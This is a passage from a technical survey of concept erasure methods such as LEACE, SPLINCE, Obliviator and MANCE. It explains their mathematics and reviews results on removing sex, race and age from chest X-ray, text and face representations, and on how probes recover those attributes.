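However, ill patients in group 1 now score only 0.4 higher than healthy patients in group 0, down from 1 on x1. This matters because such pairs make up 64% of all pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC for these pairs falls from 0.92 to 0.69. The overall AUROC for illness falls from 0.92, using x1 alone, to 0.76. A small part of this loss comes from the noise in x2, which the new combination includes.

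The attribute still shifts the score by 0.6 among people with the same label. On average, an ill patient scores 0.4 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, although x1 is the same for both. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can use this shift to help guess the patient's group.

He and colleagues derive the general rule. Let β be the difference in prevalence between the groups, here 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and let d be the amount by which illness raises a linear score on average in each group. A group's average score is the average for its healthy members plus its prevalence times d. For the two groups to have equal averages, both the healthy and the ill members of the group with more illness must score βd lower on average than their counterparts in the other group. The average gap between ill patients in the high-prevalence group and healthy patients in the other therefore shrinks from d to (1 − β)d.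 As β approaches 1, this gap approaches zero and the score can no longer separate them.

The shift follows from requiring equal averages over everyone, so any linear eraser that meets this requirement will cause it. A developer can avoid the shift by equalising the averages within each diagnosis instead.

### SPLINCE

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to protect the task by adding a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE, makes the covariance between R and A zero, as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between R and Y exactly as it was. Among the projections that do both, it makes the smallest change:

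P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

W again whitens the data. The columns of U span the whitened directions that don't covary with A. The columns of V span the directions that covary with Y, plus any that covary with neither A nor Y. SPLINCE removes the same directions from R as LEACE but moves the points onto the span of V's columns, which includes the task directions. It can't do this if A and Y covary with R in exactly the same direction, because it would have to both remove and keep that direction.

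In the worked example, with the noise still at 0.5, the surviving combination is s = x1 − 0.6·x2. Ignoring constants, LEACE turns the two coordinates into 0.82s and −0.30s, while SPLINCE turns them into 1.56s and 0.94s. SPLINCE preserves the original covariance with Y only by scaling up s, including its noise. Both versions contain only the value of s, which a retrained classifier can rescale, so it will make the same predictions from either.

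Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, an invertible linear map converts the output of one into the output of the other. Any set of weights for the first therefore has a matching set for the second that gives every patient the same score. SPLINCE can't restore the information removed to achieve linear guardedness. If the developer retrains a linear model without regularization (a penalty on large weights), and the training problem has a unique best solution, the predictions after LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE are identical.

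The choice between them matters when the developer retrains with a penalty on large weights, because a stretched signal needs smaller weights. It also matters when the last layer is left unchanged, because its old weights are then applied to inputs with a different scale. The last layer is usually left unchanged in large language models because they are expensive to retrain.

### Results on occupation biographies

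Researchers often compare these methods on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. The task is to predict the profession without relying on gender. Some professions are mostly male and others mostly female, so gender carries information about profession.

Holstege and colleagues first strengthened the overlap. They reduced the task to recognising professors and varied the training data until 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. Gender and profession were not linked in the test data. At 90%, LEACE kept only 7% of the covariance between the representation and the profession, measured by its squared length, while SAL kept 0.1% and SPLINCE, by design, kept all of it.

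When the classifier was retrained with a penalty, SPLINCE was more accurate than the other methods as the link between gender and profession grew stronger, both overall and for the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. The difference disappeared when Holstege and colleagues reduced the penalty almost to zero, which is consistent with their proof. So SPLINCE's advantage seems to come from making the remaining signal easier for a penalised classifier to use.

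The methods barely differed on the full dataset. The gap in the table is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, last layer unchanged | Gap | Accuracy, last layer retrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| SAL | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLINCE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

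Erasure reduced accuracy only slightly here, but it left most of the gap in place. The retrained accuracies have standard errors of more than one point, so they don't establish a ranking of the methods. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender and profession are too weakly linked in the full dataset for the choice of method to matter.

Earlier experiments on the same biographies found larger effects, though they used BERT without first adapting it to the task and averaged the gap over professions differently. INLP narrowed the gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. LEACE narrowed the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues then retrained the profession classifier on the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. This is probably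 because equal averages over the whole dataset leave gender differences within each profession, which the retrained classifier could use.

Holstege and colleagues also tested the methods on Llama language models without retraining. They measured how a profession's stereotype ("plumber") and its literal gender ("waitress") affect the odds that a model continues a sentence with "he" rather than "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score originally multiplied these odds by 3.6, and a one-unit increase in the literal score by 15.7. LEACE lowered the two figures to 0.85 and 12.1. SPLINCE lowered the first to 0.79 but raised the second to 24.3, well above its original value. Preserving a covariance therefore does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour. On another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, SPLINCE did worse as the researchers applied it to more layers.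 They have no theory of when SPLINCE should do better than LEACE.

### Orthogonalization of chest X-ray embeddings

A developer who knows each new patient's attributes can use them directly to remove linear information about them from an embedding. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) used a linear regression to predict each number in the embedding from age, sex and race, and kept only the residual, the part that the regression could not explain. The residual has no linear relationship with any of the three attributes.

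*LEACE* also gives a version of this idea for developers who know A, and proves that it changes R even less than the standard formula does. In the worked example, this version subtracts 0.6·A from x1 and A from x2. The remainder of x1 has the same four averages as before (0.4, 1, −0.6 and 0), so performance on pairs from different groups is still reduced. But the AUROC is 0.79 instead of 0.76, because the developer has subtracted the true value of A rather than the noisy x2.

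Weber and colleagues applied the method to embeddings from three pretrained models, using scans from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The strongest model on MIMIC-CXR was a foundation model from Google. A disease classifier using its original embeddings predicted half the odds of fluid around the lungs for a Black patient as for a White patient of the same age and sex. Ten more years of age raised the predicted odds by about 52%. Orthogonalization reduced both effects to exactly zero. It also lowered the AUROC of a linear probe from 0.979 to 0.507 for sex and from 0.848 to 0.501 for recognising White patients.

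These results are weak evidence that the method works on new patients, because the arithmetic almost guarantees them. Weber and colleagues refitted the regression on the test patients, using those patients' own attributes, so a linear disease score computed from the residuals can't have a linear relationship with the attributes in the same data. A clinic would need to record age, sex and race for every patient whose embedding it edited, and to process patients in batches, since applying the formula to one patient alone would remove the whole embedding.

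After erasure, the Google model's average AUROC for diagnosis across findings fell by 1.39%, from 0.789 to about 0.778. With the other two models on MIMIC-CXR, it fell by 0.14%. On CheXpert, the average sometimes rose. One model's average rose by 1.83%, and its AUROC for pneumonia went from 0.610 to 0.652. Removing group differences unrelated to disease may make the remaining signal easier to learn. The gain may also reflect the training, since the researchers ran each classifier for ten passes through the data without tuning the settings.

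Orthogonalization also narrowed most differences in diagnostic performance between groups. For example, one group's AUROC for detecting fluid around the lungs went from 12.5% below the overall figure to 7.8% below it.

The losses are much smaller than in the worked example partly because race and diagnosis are much more weakly linked in these data. For fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, the prevalence gap between White and Black patients gives a β of 0.08. By He and colleagues' rule, equalising the averages shrinks the gap between ill White patients and healthy Black patients by 8%, compared with 60% in the example.

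## Nonlinear erasure and removal during training

Linear erasure leaves an attribute readable whenever the groups differ in something other than their averages. Suppose that one coordinate of R is always 0 for men and is −1 or +1 with equal probability for women. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe learns nothing from this coordinate, but a probe that squares it can identify everyone's sex. To stop every probe from recovering the attribute, a method has to give R the same distribution in every group (marginal invariance).

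Requiring a representation to defeat every probe, rather than only linear ones, leaves the developer fewer representations to choose from. Any representation that defeats every probe also defeats the linear ones, but most linearly guarded representations fail against some nonlinear probe. The best representation that meets the stricter requirement therefore can't predict the diagnosis better than the best linearly guarded one, and may predict it worse.

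### Training against an adversary

Developers can remove A while the network is still learning its task. An encoder turns X into R, a task head predicts Y from R, and an adversary, usually a small neural network, tries to predict A from R. Call their prediction errors L_Y and L_A. The adversary adjusts its weights to reduce L_A, while the encoder and the task head adjust theirs to reduce

L_Y − γ·L_A

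The encoder's objective therefore improves as the adversary gets worse at predicting A, and γ sets how much weight this has relative to the task. Developers usually implement this with gradient reversal. The training signal from the adversary indicates how to change R to make A easier to predict, and a reversal layer flips its sign before it reaches the encoder.

An adversary that always found the best possible prediction would be reduced to a constant guess only if R were independent of A. A real adversary is a single network partway through its training, and the encoder can defeat it by moving the information about A into a form that this network can't decode. The encoder can also push the adversary's accuracy below chance, but when A is binary this doesn't hide it, because reversing the predictions makes them better than chance.

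In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) show that a probe can fail to detect an attribute that is still present. They trained an encoder to hide gender in the occupation biographies, using a measure of statistical dependence instead of an adversary. Neural-network probes then predicted gender no better than chance, but a support vector machine (a classifier that compares each point with stored examples) still reached about 80% accuracy. When the researchers compressed the representation to fewer dimensions and retrained the neural networks, these also reached about 80%, so the first networks had failed to learn information that was already there. Such failures are one reason why newly trained probes often recover an attribute that an adversary could no longer find.

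Adversarial training is still used for chest X-rays. In *Stride-Net*, Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026) cut each X-ray into patches, keep those that best match a text embedding of the disease label, and apply gradient reversal to the result. Their printed objective also includes the error of a second classifier for the sensitive attribute, with a positive sign. That term would train the encoder to keep the attribute, unless the training code blocks its gradient from reaching the encoder.

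The task was to recognise X-rays with no abnormal finding. In the table, the ratio is the lowest true positive rate among the racial groups divided by the highest, averaged over the classes. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR accuracy | Ratio | CheXpert accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.898 | 0.480 |
| Vision transformer without the additions | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.853 | 0.751 |
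| Stride-Net | 0.805 | 0.870 | 0.903 | 0.803 |

Rashid and colleagues compare Stride-Net with ResNet-18, an older type of network, and with two earlier systems, UBAIA and CheXclusion. Stride-Net improved the ratio much less over UBAIA, which had already reached 0.830 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.745 on CheXpert, than over the ResNet. Stride-Net is built on a vision transformer, and the plain transformer had a ratio of 0.751 on CheXpert, so most of the gain over the ResNet there may come from the change of network. When they divided patients by both race and gender, Stride-Net's ratio was only slightly higher than the ResNet's, at 0.705 versus 0.685 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.466 versus 0.460 on CheXpert. The accuracy gains are more encouraging because they suggest that this kind of training need not harm diagnosis. Neither the ratio nor accuracy measures how much race remains in R, which requires training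 a new probe. Rashid and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier adversarial and distribution-matching methods haven't consistently beaten ordinary training in medical imaging.

### Matching the groups' distributions

Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a formula for how far apart the groups are, which developers add to the training loss as a penalty. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a similarity score that is 1 when two representations coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart:

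MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

In the example with the squared coordinate, suppose similarity is exp(−distance²/2). It averages 1 among men, 0.57 among women and 0.61 between the sexes, so MMD² is 1 + 0.57 − 1.22 = 0.35, even though the two sexes have the same mean. With a Gaussian kernel like this one, the MMD between two whole populations is zero only if their distributions are identical. In training, however, developers estimate MMD from a limited sample, and the estimate can be near zero even when the groups differ in ways too fine to detect with the chosen kernel.

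Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, apply the same idea to finished embeddings. Their method, LEOPARD, learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of directions and minimizes the MMD between groups in what remains. Keeping fewer directions erases more of A, but also more of everything else. They prefer a projection to a flexible neural network because it preserves distances within the kept directions and can't be undone. However, the method assumes that all the information about A lies in directions the developer can delete. Training may leave small differences between the groups' averages, which a linear probe could use, so one version of LEOPARD runs a form of LEACE first.

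Unlike adversaries and MMD penalties, fair normalizing flows let developers calculate a limit on how accurately any probe could identify a person's group. A normalizing flow is a neural network that can run backwards, because each output comes from exactly one input, and developers can calculate the probability density of its outputs from that of its inputs. They train a separate flow for each group so that both groups' outputs have the same distribution, while a classifier learns to predict Y from those outputs. The two output densities determine how often the best possible probe would be right. For two groups of equal size, this is (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the output distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

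The usual weakness is that developers have to estimate the input densities from data. The limit on how well probes can recover the sensitive attribute is only as reliable as those estimates, and the density of X-ray images is far harder to estimate than that of a table with a dozen columns. The system also needs to know each new patient's group to choose the right flow.

### Obliviator and the curve of utility against leakage

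Akbari and colleagues propose Obliviator, which edits a finished representation in rounds, and they measure what remains after each round. The method relies on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures covariance between smooth functions of R and smooth functions of A. This lets it detect nonlinear relationships between R and A as well as the linear ones that ordinary covariance detects. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if R and A are independent.

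Earlier kernel methods computed a large set of nonlinear features from R and ran a linear eraser on those. This stops a linear probe that uses the same features, but not one that combines them nonlinearly. Obliviator instead trains a small network whose output R′ should have no dependence on A that HSIC can detect. In round i, the network minimises

HSIC(R′, A) − τ₁·HSIC(R′, R) − τ₂·HSIC(R′, Rᵢ) − τ₃·HSIC(R′, Y)

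R is the original representation, Rᵢ is the version that enters the round, and the τ weights set how much each kind of information matters. Developers leave out the last term if they don't know the task. The second half of the round searches for functions of R′ that covary strongly with R, Rᵢ and Y but not at all with A, and passes their values to the next round. When Akbari and colleagues tried to do all of this in a single round, the accuracy of gender probes fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated above chance.

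They tested Obliviator on the same kind of tweets that Ravfogel and colleagues had used to test INLP, again varying the share of happy tweets written in African American English and using dialect as a proxy for race. The table shows a sentiment classifier's accuracy at successive stages of erasure when Obliviator didn't have the sentiment labels.

| Accuracy of the best race probe | 50% of happy tweets | 60% | 70% | 80% |
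|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When dialect and sentiment were unrelated, near-complete erasure lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. At 80%, it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, to not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This decline steepened as erasure increased. Reducing the probe's accuracy to 75% lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 points, while each of the next two steps lowered it by more than 6.

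Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss of accuracy to sampling, because a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly race and sentiment are related. A simpler reason would also apply even if the sample were accurate. Suppose that 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African American English, and that a classifier recognises sentiment correctly 75% of the time in both dialects. Someone who sees only its predictions can guess that the tweets labelled happy are in African American English and the rest aren't, and will be right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. Reducing this to 55% requires the classifier's accuracy to fall to about 58%, close to the 57.8% in the table. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation may not hold for a classifier that makes different mistakes in the two dialects.

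The last traces of an attribute are also the slowest to remove. On biographies encoded by a version of BERT adapted to the task, Obliviator took 43 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender probes from 99.4% to 70%. Getting from 63% to chance took about 5,600 of the total 5,900 seconds. None of the other methods that Akbari and colleagues tested on adapted BERT models, including an adversarial one, reached chance. The best of them stopped 12 to 14 points above it on three text tasks.

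Obliviator preserved task accuracy better when it started from a stronger language model. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and access to the profession labels, it erased gender from the model's representations of the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link. That seems right for the accuracy lost because the model's representation mixes A with Y. But a better model can't prevent the loss that comes from A and Y being associated in the population, because even a perfect prediction of Y would then reveal something about A.

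### Erasing "Male" from face embeddings

Testing an eraser on a single task label can't show how much other information it destroys. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) therefore tested whether erasing one attribute of a face preserves others. They used CLIP, a pretrained image model, to embed celebrity photographs from CelebA, which has 40 labels such as "Male" and "Smiling".

Their method, MANCE, assumes that embeddings of real inputs lie on a thin, curved region of the space (a manifold), and that edits do less damage if they stay within it. For each embedding, MANCE finds the nearest unedited embeddings and the main directions in which they vary. It then takes the direction that most affects a nonlinear probe for A and keeps only the part that lies along those main directions. Finally, it moves the embedding in the resulting direction by at most a tenth of the average distance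 to its neighbours. MANCE repeats these steps for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and also deletes the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most.

To test erasing "Male", Avitan and colleagues chose two sets of five attributes to preserve. The attributes least correlated with "Male" were narrow eyes, blurriness, straight hair, a receding hairline and pale skin, with correlations of 0.02 to 0.10 in absolute value. The most correlated were lipstick (0.80), heavy makeup (0.68), having no beard (0.52), attractiveness (0.45) and stubble (0.42). The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a new nonlinear probe for "Male" was than a constant guess. Each method is measured at the stage where it erased the most while reducing accuracy on the five preserved attributes by no more than 5 points on average. IGBP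 is an earlier nonlinear eraser that moves embeddings towards a probe's decision boundary.

| Method | Sparing the five least correlated | Sparing the five most correlated |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| INLP | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| IGBP | 33.7 | 33.0 |
| Obliviator | 0.0 | No stage within the limit |
| MANCE++ without the neighbour constraint | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37.3 |

Three methods could hide "Male" completely while sparing unrelated attributes, but none could do so while sparing lipstick, makeup and beards. MANCE++ left the same 37.3 points as LEACE, so its nonlinear steps seem to have achieved nothing before they exceeded the limit. A similar problem arose with four other attributes, each of which has a correlation of at least 0.69 with an attribute that MANCE++ had to spare. It left 28.7 points for lipstick and 13.0 for heavy makeup, and none of its stages stayed within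 the limit for smiling or high cheekbones.

This would be expected if much of what the embedding encodes about "Male" consists of those same attributes. Lipstick, makeup and beards predict a celebrity's recorded sex quite well, so hiding sex means hiding some of these attributes too.

The results look better across the full set of 40 attributes. With the same 5-point limit, and with the most correlated attributes as the ones to preserve, MANCE++ reached chance on 33. But INLP, a linear method, reached chance on 26. Many of the attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so a probe that always predicts "no" is right nearly every time, and a better probe can score only slightly higher. The test also used only 300 images.

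Erasure reduced task performance only slightly on text. Avitan and colleagues erased gender from 13 language models' encodings of biographies. Always guessing the more common gender in these biographies is right 53.9% of the time.

| Erasure | Accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe | Change in profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 74.3% | +0.2 points |
| LEACE and the two variance directions | 68.7% | −1.6 points |
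| MANCE++ | 53.9% | −1.4 points |

The stronger erasers reduced task performance more than LEACE did, though by less than two points. When the loss was limited to 5 points, MANCE++ reduced leakage to chance level on 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator on none. The Obliviator result conflicts with the complete erasure that Akbari and colleagues report, but the conditions differed. In a timing test on one of the 13 models, Obliviator ran for 24 seconds on a small sample of biographies, whereas its developers ran it for between seven minutes and an hour and a half on larger datasets. Avitan and colleagues also measured leakage with a small neural network, a kind of probe that failed to detect gender in the developers' own tests of Obliviator when a support vector machine succeeded. Their results show that MANCE++ defeats this kind of probe, but other kinds might still recover the attribute.

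### The limits of perfect erasure

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, study the most information an eraser could keep. They measure information in bits. The entropy H(R) is the uncertainty about the original representation R, and H(R | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. The mutual information I(R′; A) is how much the edited representation R′ reduces uncertainty about A. Erasure is perfect if I(R′; A) = 0, which means no probe can recover any information about A from R′. They call I(R′; R), the information R′ keeps about R, the eraser's utility.

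They prove that a perfect eraser can keep at most H(R | A) bits. The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three variables:

I(R′; R) = I(R′; A) + I(R′; R | A) − I(R′; A | R)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is also zero, because the eraser computes R′ from R alone, so R′ has no information about A beyond what R contains. That leaves I(R′; R | A), the information R′ gives about R once A is known, which can't exceed H(R | A), the uncertainty about R given A.

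The theory assumes finitely many possible representations, each occurring in only one group. The representation R then determines the group A, so H(R | A) equals H(R) − H(A), and the unavoidable loss is H(A). For two groups of equal size, this loss is one bit, regardless of the size of the representation.

An eraser reaches the bound only if someone who knew both R′ and A could reconstruct R exactly. This requires a one-to-one match between the groups' representations, in which matched representations have the same probability within their groups. For example, suppose group 0 has the representations a and b, group 1 has c and d, and all four are equally likely. An eraser can turn a and c into one value and b and d into another. The result reveals nothing about the group and keeps one of the original two bits, which is the maximum.

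If the groups' probabilities don't match, perfect erasure is still possible, but the eraser has to map some representations at random and keeps less information than the bound allows. Finding the best random mapping is computationally intractable in general, so Chowdhury and colleagues use an approximation. On synthetic data that met the matching condition, their method reached the bound without leaking the attribute. LEACE and INLP kept a lot of information but leaked the attribute, while two earlier nonlinear erasers hid it at the expense of much of the other information. For real embeddings, they had to estimate the groups' distributions from samples, so the guarantee was no longer exact.

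Developers may also accept some leakage. If u exceeds H(R | A), an eraser that keeps u bits must leak at least u − H(R | A) bits about A. Past that threshold, every extra bit kept adds at least one bit to the minimum leakage.

Losing one bit can remove all the information about a yes-or-no diagnosis, because the diagnosis contains at most one bit and the theory treats all bits as equally valuable. Suppose that two equal groups each have four equally likely representations, and that each representation belongs to either an ill or a healthy patient. A perfect eraser that reaches the bound pairs every representation in one group with one in the other. If two of the four are ill in both groups, it can pair ill with ill and healthy with healthy, and a classifier can still diagnose everyone correctly. If one is ill in the first group and three in the second, at least two of the four pairs must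 combine an ill patient with a healthy one. A classifier can only guess for those pairs, so its accuracy is at most 75%. If everyone in one group is healthy and everyone in the other is ill, all four pairs are mixed and accuracy falls to 50%. The eraser keeps two of the three original bits in every case. Even when both groups have the same proportion of ill patients, an eraser that doesn't know the diagnoses may pair ill patients with healthy ones and reach the bound while making the representation useless for diagnosis.

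## Recovering an attribute after erasure

Researchers usually call an attribute erased when a probe they trained can no longer predict it from R. Others can often predict it again when they try a different probe, test other patients, average several images of the same patient or train the model further.

### A new probe after adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's failure during training is poor evidence of erasure. They trained a network to tell happy tweets from sad ones while an adversary tried to predict the writer's race, with dialect as a proxy. After 50 passes through the balanced data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe, with the same design as the adversary, on its representations. The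 probe reached 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. A probe on an encoder trained without an adversary reached 64.5%, so the adversary had removed some of the information but not all.

The same thing happened when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. New probes reached 63.1% for race, 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age. They also beat chance on the encoder's own training tweets, so the problem was not just that the encoder failed to hide the attributes in tweets it hadn't seen.

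Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, gave the adversary more weight, and used several at once. The new probe's accuracy for race in the happy-or-sad task rose from 56.0% to 57.4% with two adversaries but fell to 54.8% with five, and with ten the network couldn't learn its task. No setting brought new probes closer than about three points to chance. Rare words may be part of the reason, because the tweets whose dialect the new probes consistently recognised contained rarer words, which the encoder had not seen often enough to learn to hide.

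### Stronger probes

A new probe can also miss the attribute if it is too simple. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, applied adversarial training to health records to hide patients' ages. Earlier researchers had tested this approach with logistic regression, a linear method weaker than the adversary used to train the encoder. Song and Shmatikov used a probe as powerful as the adversary and found far more leakage. Their probe put 32.0% of patients in the right age band, compared with 32.5% without erasure and 16.0% for guessing.

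Converting an erased representation into another form can make hidden information easier to find. In one experiment on face photographs, a network was trained to convert the erased representation into the kind that a race classifier would compute. A probe predicted race with 59.4% accuracy from the converted representation, compared with 53.3% from the erased one and 62.2% without erasure. Guessing would give 42.5%. The conversion can't create information about the person's race, so the probe on the erased representation must have missed some that was already there.

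Linear erasers have the same weakness by design. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, used LEACE and another linear method to erase gender from four language models' representations of biographies. Linear probes could no longer predict gender, but a small neural network could. The researchers' own method, TaCo, splits the representation into components and deletes those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. They argue that no model can recover the deleted components. However, the remaining components may also carry gender, and the researchers acknowledge that a component can mix gender with occupation.

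Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran the broadest of these tests. They chose their probes with automated machine learning, software that tries many types of models and settings and keeps the best. They tested eight erasure methods on six tabular datasets, covering subjects such as census incomes and criminal reoffending. In total, they fitted about 225,000 models and ran the automated search about 110,000 times.

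Four of the eight methods failed, including one that used gradient reversal. Probes still predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all settings. With the other four, which either add random noise to R or round its values coarsely, probe accuracy fell towards chance as the researchers gave erasure more weight. Noise may matter more than the choice of penalty. Two of the eight methods penalise the maximum mean discrepancy between groups, and only the one that also adds noise succeeded, though the two differ in other ways.

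The failures are easy to overlook because the models' decisions can still look fair. On the reoffending data, the gradient-reversal method produced similar rates of positive predictions across ethnic groups, but ethnicity could still be recovered from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when A and Y are correlated, a classifier that is bad at predicting Y will also treat the groups more equally, so equal decisions are not evidence that A has been erased.

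They also prove a theorem about why methods without noise struggle. If every layer of a network is one-to-one, different inputs always produce different representations. Someone with unlimited precision could then work back from R to X, so

I(R; A) = I(X; A)

and the network has removed no information about A. Training may push the groups' representations to within a millionth of each other, but a probe that magnifies the difference can still separate them. The theorem doesn't cover networks that add noise, round their values or set negative numbers to zero, as many modern networks do. It also doesn't cover a layer that merges different inputs by deleting a direction. Its practical force is limited, since a real probe has finite data and precision, but the experiments point the same way. A version of the gradient-reversal network that sets negative numbers to zero didn't consistently remove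 the attribute either.

### New data

LEACE makes the groups' averages equal only in the data used to fit it. A linear probe trained and tested on those same data will always score exactly 0.5, so this test can't show whether a linear probe could recover the attribute for new people.

He and colleagues measured the difference on celebrity photographs. They fitted LEACE to one set of people, trained probes on a second set and tested them on a third. They did this for 85 task-attribute pairs and four image models.

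| Probe | Tested on | Average AUROC across models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear | New people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Linear or neural network, whichever did better in validation | New people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

Most of the recovered information came from using a nonlinear probe, and only a little from testing new people. The linear trace could be larger with a smaller dataset.

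### Further training

Erasing A from one layer of a network can leave it in earlier layers. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to recognise gender from face photographs and used an adversary to erase the person's identity from the last layer before the output. They attached new layers to an earlier part of the network and trained the resulting network to recognise identity. This network was up to 5.6 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same photographs, even at the strongest erasure setting.

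Erasing identity from the first layer mostly blocked this route, but it also lowered accuracy for gender, by 1.7 points at the weakest setting and 45 points at the strongest. Early layers detect general visual features that many tasks need, so it is hard to stop one task from using them without harming the others.

Recovering the attribute this way requires access to the network's weights, so a hospital that releases only erased embeddings isn't exposed to it. But if a developer publishes a network with LEACE added at the end, anyone can skip the erasure step and use the original embeddings.

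### Linear erasure on chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the embeddings of 44,622 CheXpert images from 15,000 patients. The embeddings came from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, and RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. They then trained new probes on the embeddings averaged by patient.

| Model and attribute | Linear probe before | After | Nonlinear probe before | After |
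|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

The nonlinear probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings almost perfectly. More surprisingly, a linear probe still reached 0.683. Askari and Golnari suggest that this may be because they fitted LEACE to single images but trained the probes on patient averages. Patients left out of the fitting can't be the cause, because it included all 15,000.

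This could happen, for example, if one coordinate of R is 0 in every image of a man, 1 in each of one woman's three images, and −3 in another woman's only image. The average over images is then 0 for both sexes, so LEACE has no difference to remove. But the two women's averages are 1 and −3, which average −1, while every man's average is 0. A linear probe on patient averages can therefore recover some information about sex. Anyone with several images of each patient could use this method.

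The score of 0.442 for age is below chance, probably because of how the researchers divided the data. If the groups' averages match over all patients, any small difference among the patients used to train the probe must be reversed among the rest, so the probe learns a direction that is wrong for them.

Erasure lowered the AUROC for diagnosis by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO. Askari and Golnari also measured underdiagnosis, here how often the classifier labelled X-rays with a finding as having none. The gaps below, in percentage points, compare each age group with the largest one, and Black patients with White patients.

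| Measure | BiomedCLIP before | After | RAD-DINO before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, Black patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Membership attack AUROC | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |

For patients under 40, the gap narrowed by 11.3 points with BiomedCLIP (95% interval 7.3 to 15.3) and by 3.5 points with RAD-DINO (2.7 to 4.2). The change for Black patients with BiomedCLIP is uncertain because its interval includes zero.

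These results suggest that even incomplete erasure can make a model fairer. They also show that a probe score is a poor guide to unfairness, since sex was the easiest attribute to predict, yet the underdiagnosis gap between the sexes was close to zero before and after erasure.

The results for privacy are much worse, since sex remained readable and the membership attack, which is meant to tell whether a classifier was trained on a given X-ray, worked as well as before. For the attack, Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. The attack relies on the difference in how strongly classifiers favour an X-ray's correct labels when they have trained on it and when they haven't.

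The attack's success depended much more on how the researchers trained the classifier. In a single run on RAD-DINO's original embeddings, cutting training from 30 to five passes through the data lowered the attack's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.694, while the AUROC for diagnosis stayed at 0.770. Patients with many findings or unusual embeddings tended to be more exposed. In CheXpert, a patient's exposure was almost unrelated to how easily a linear probe could read their sex, race or age, with all 72 correlations at most 0.035 in absolute value.

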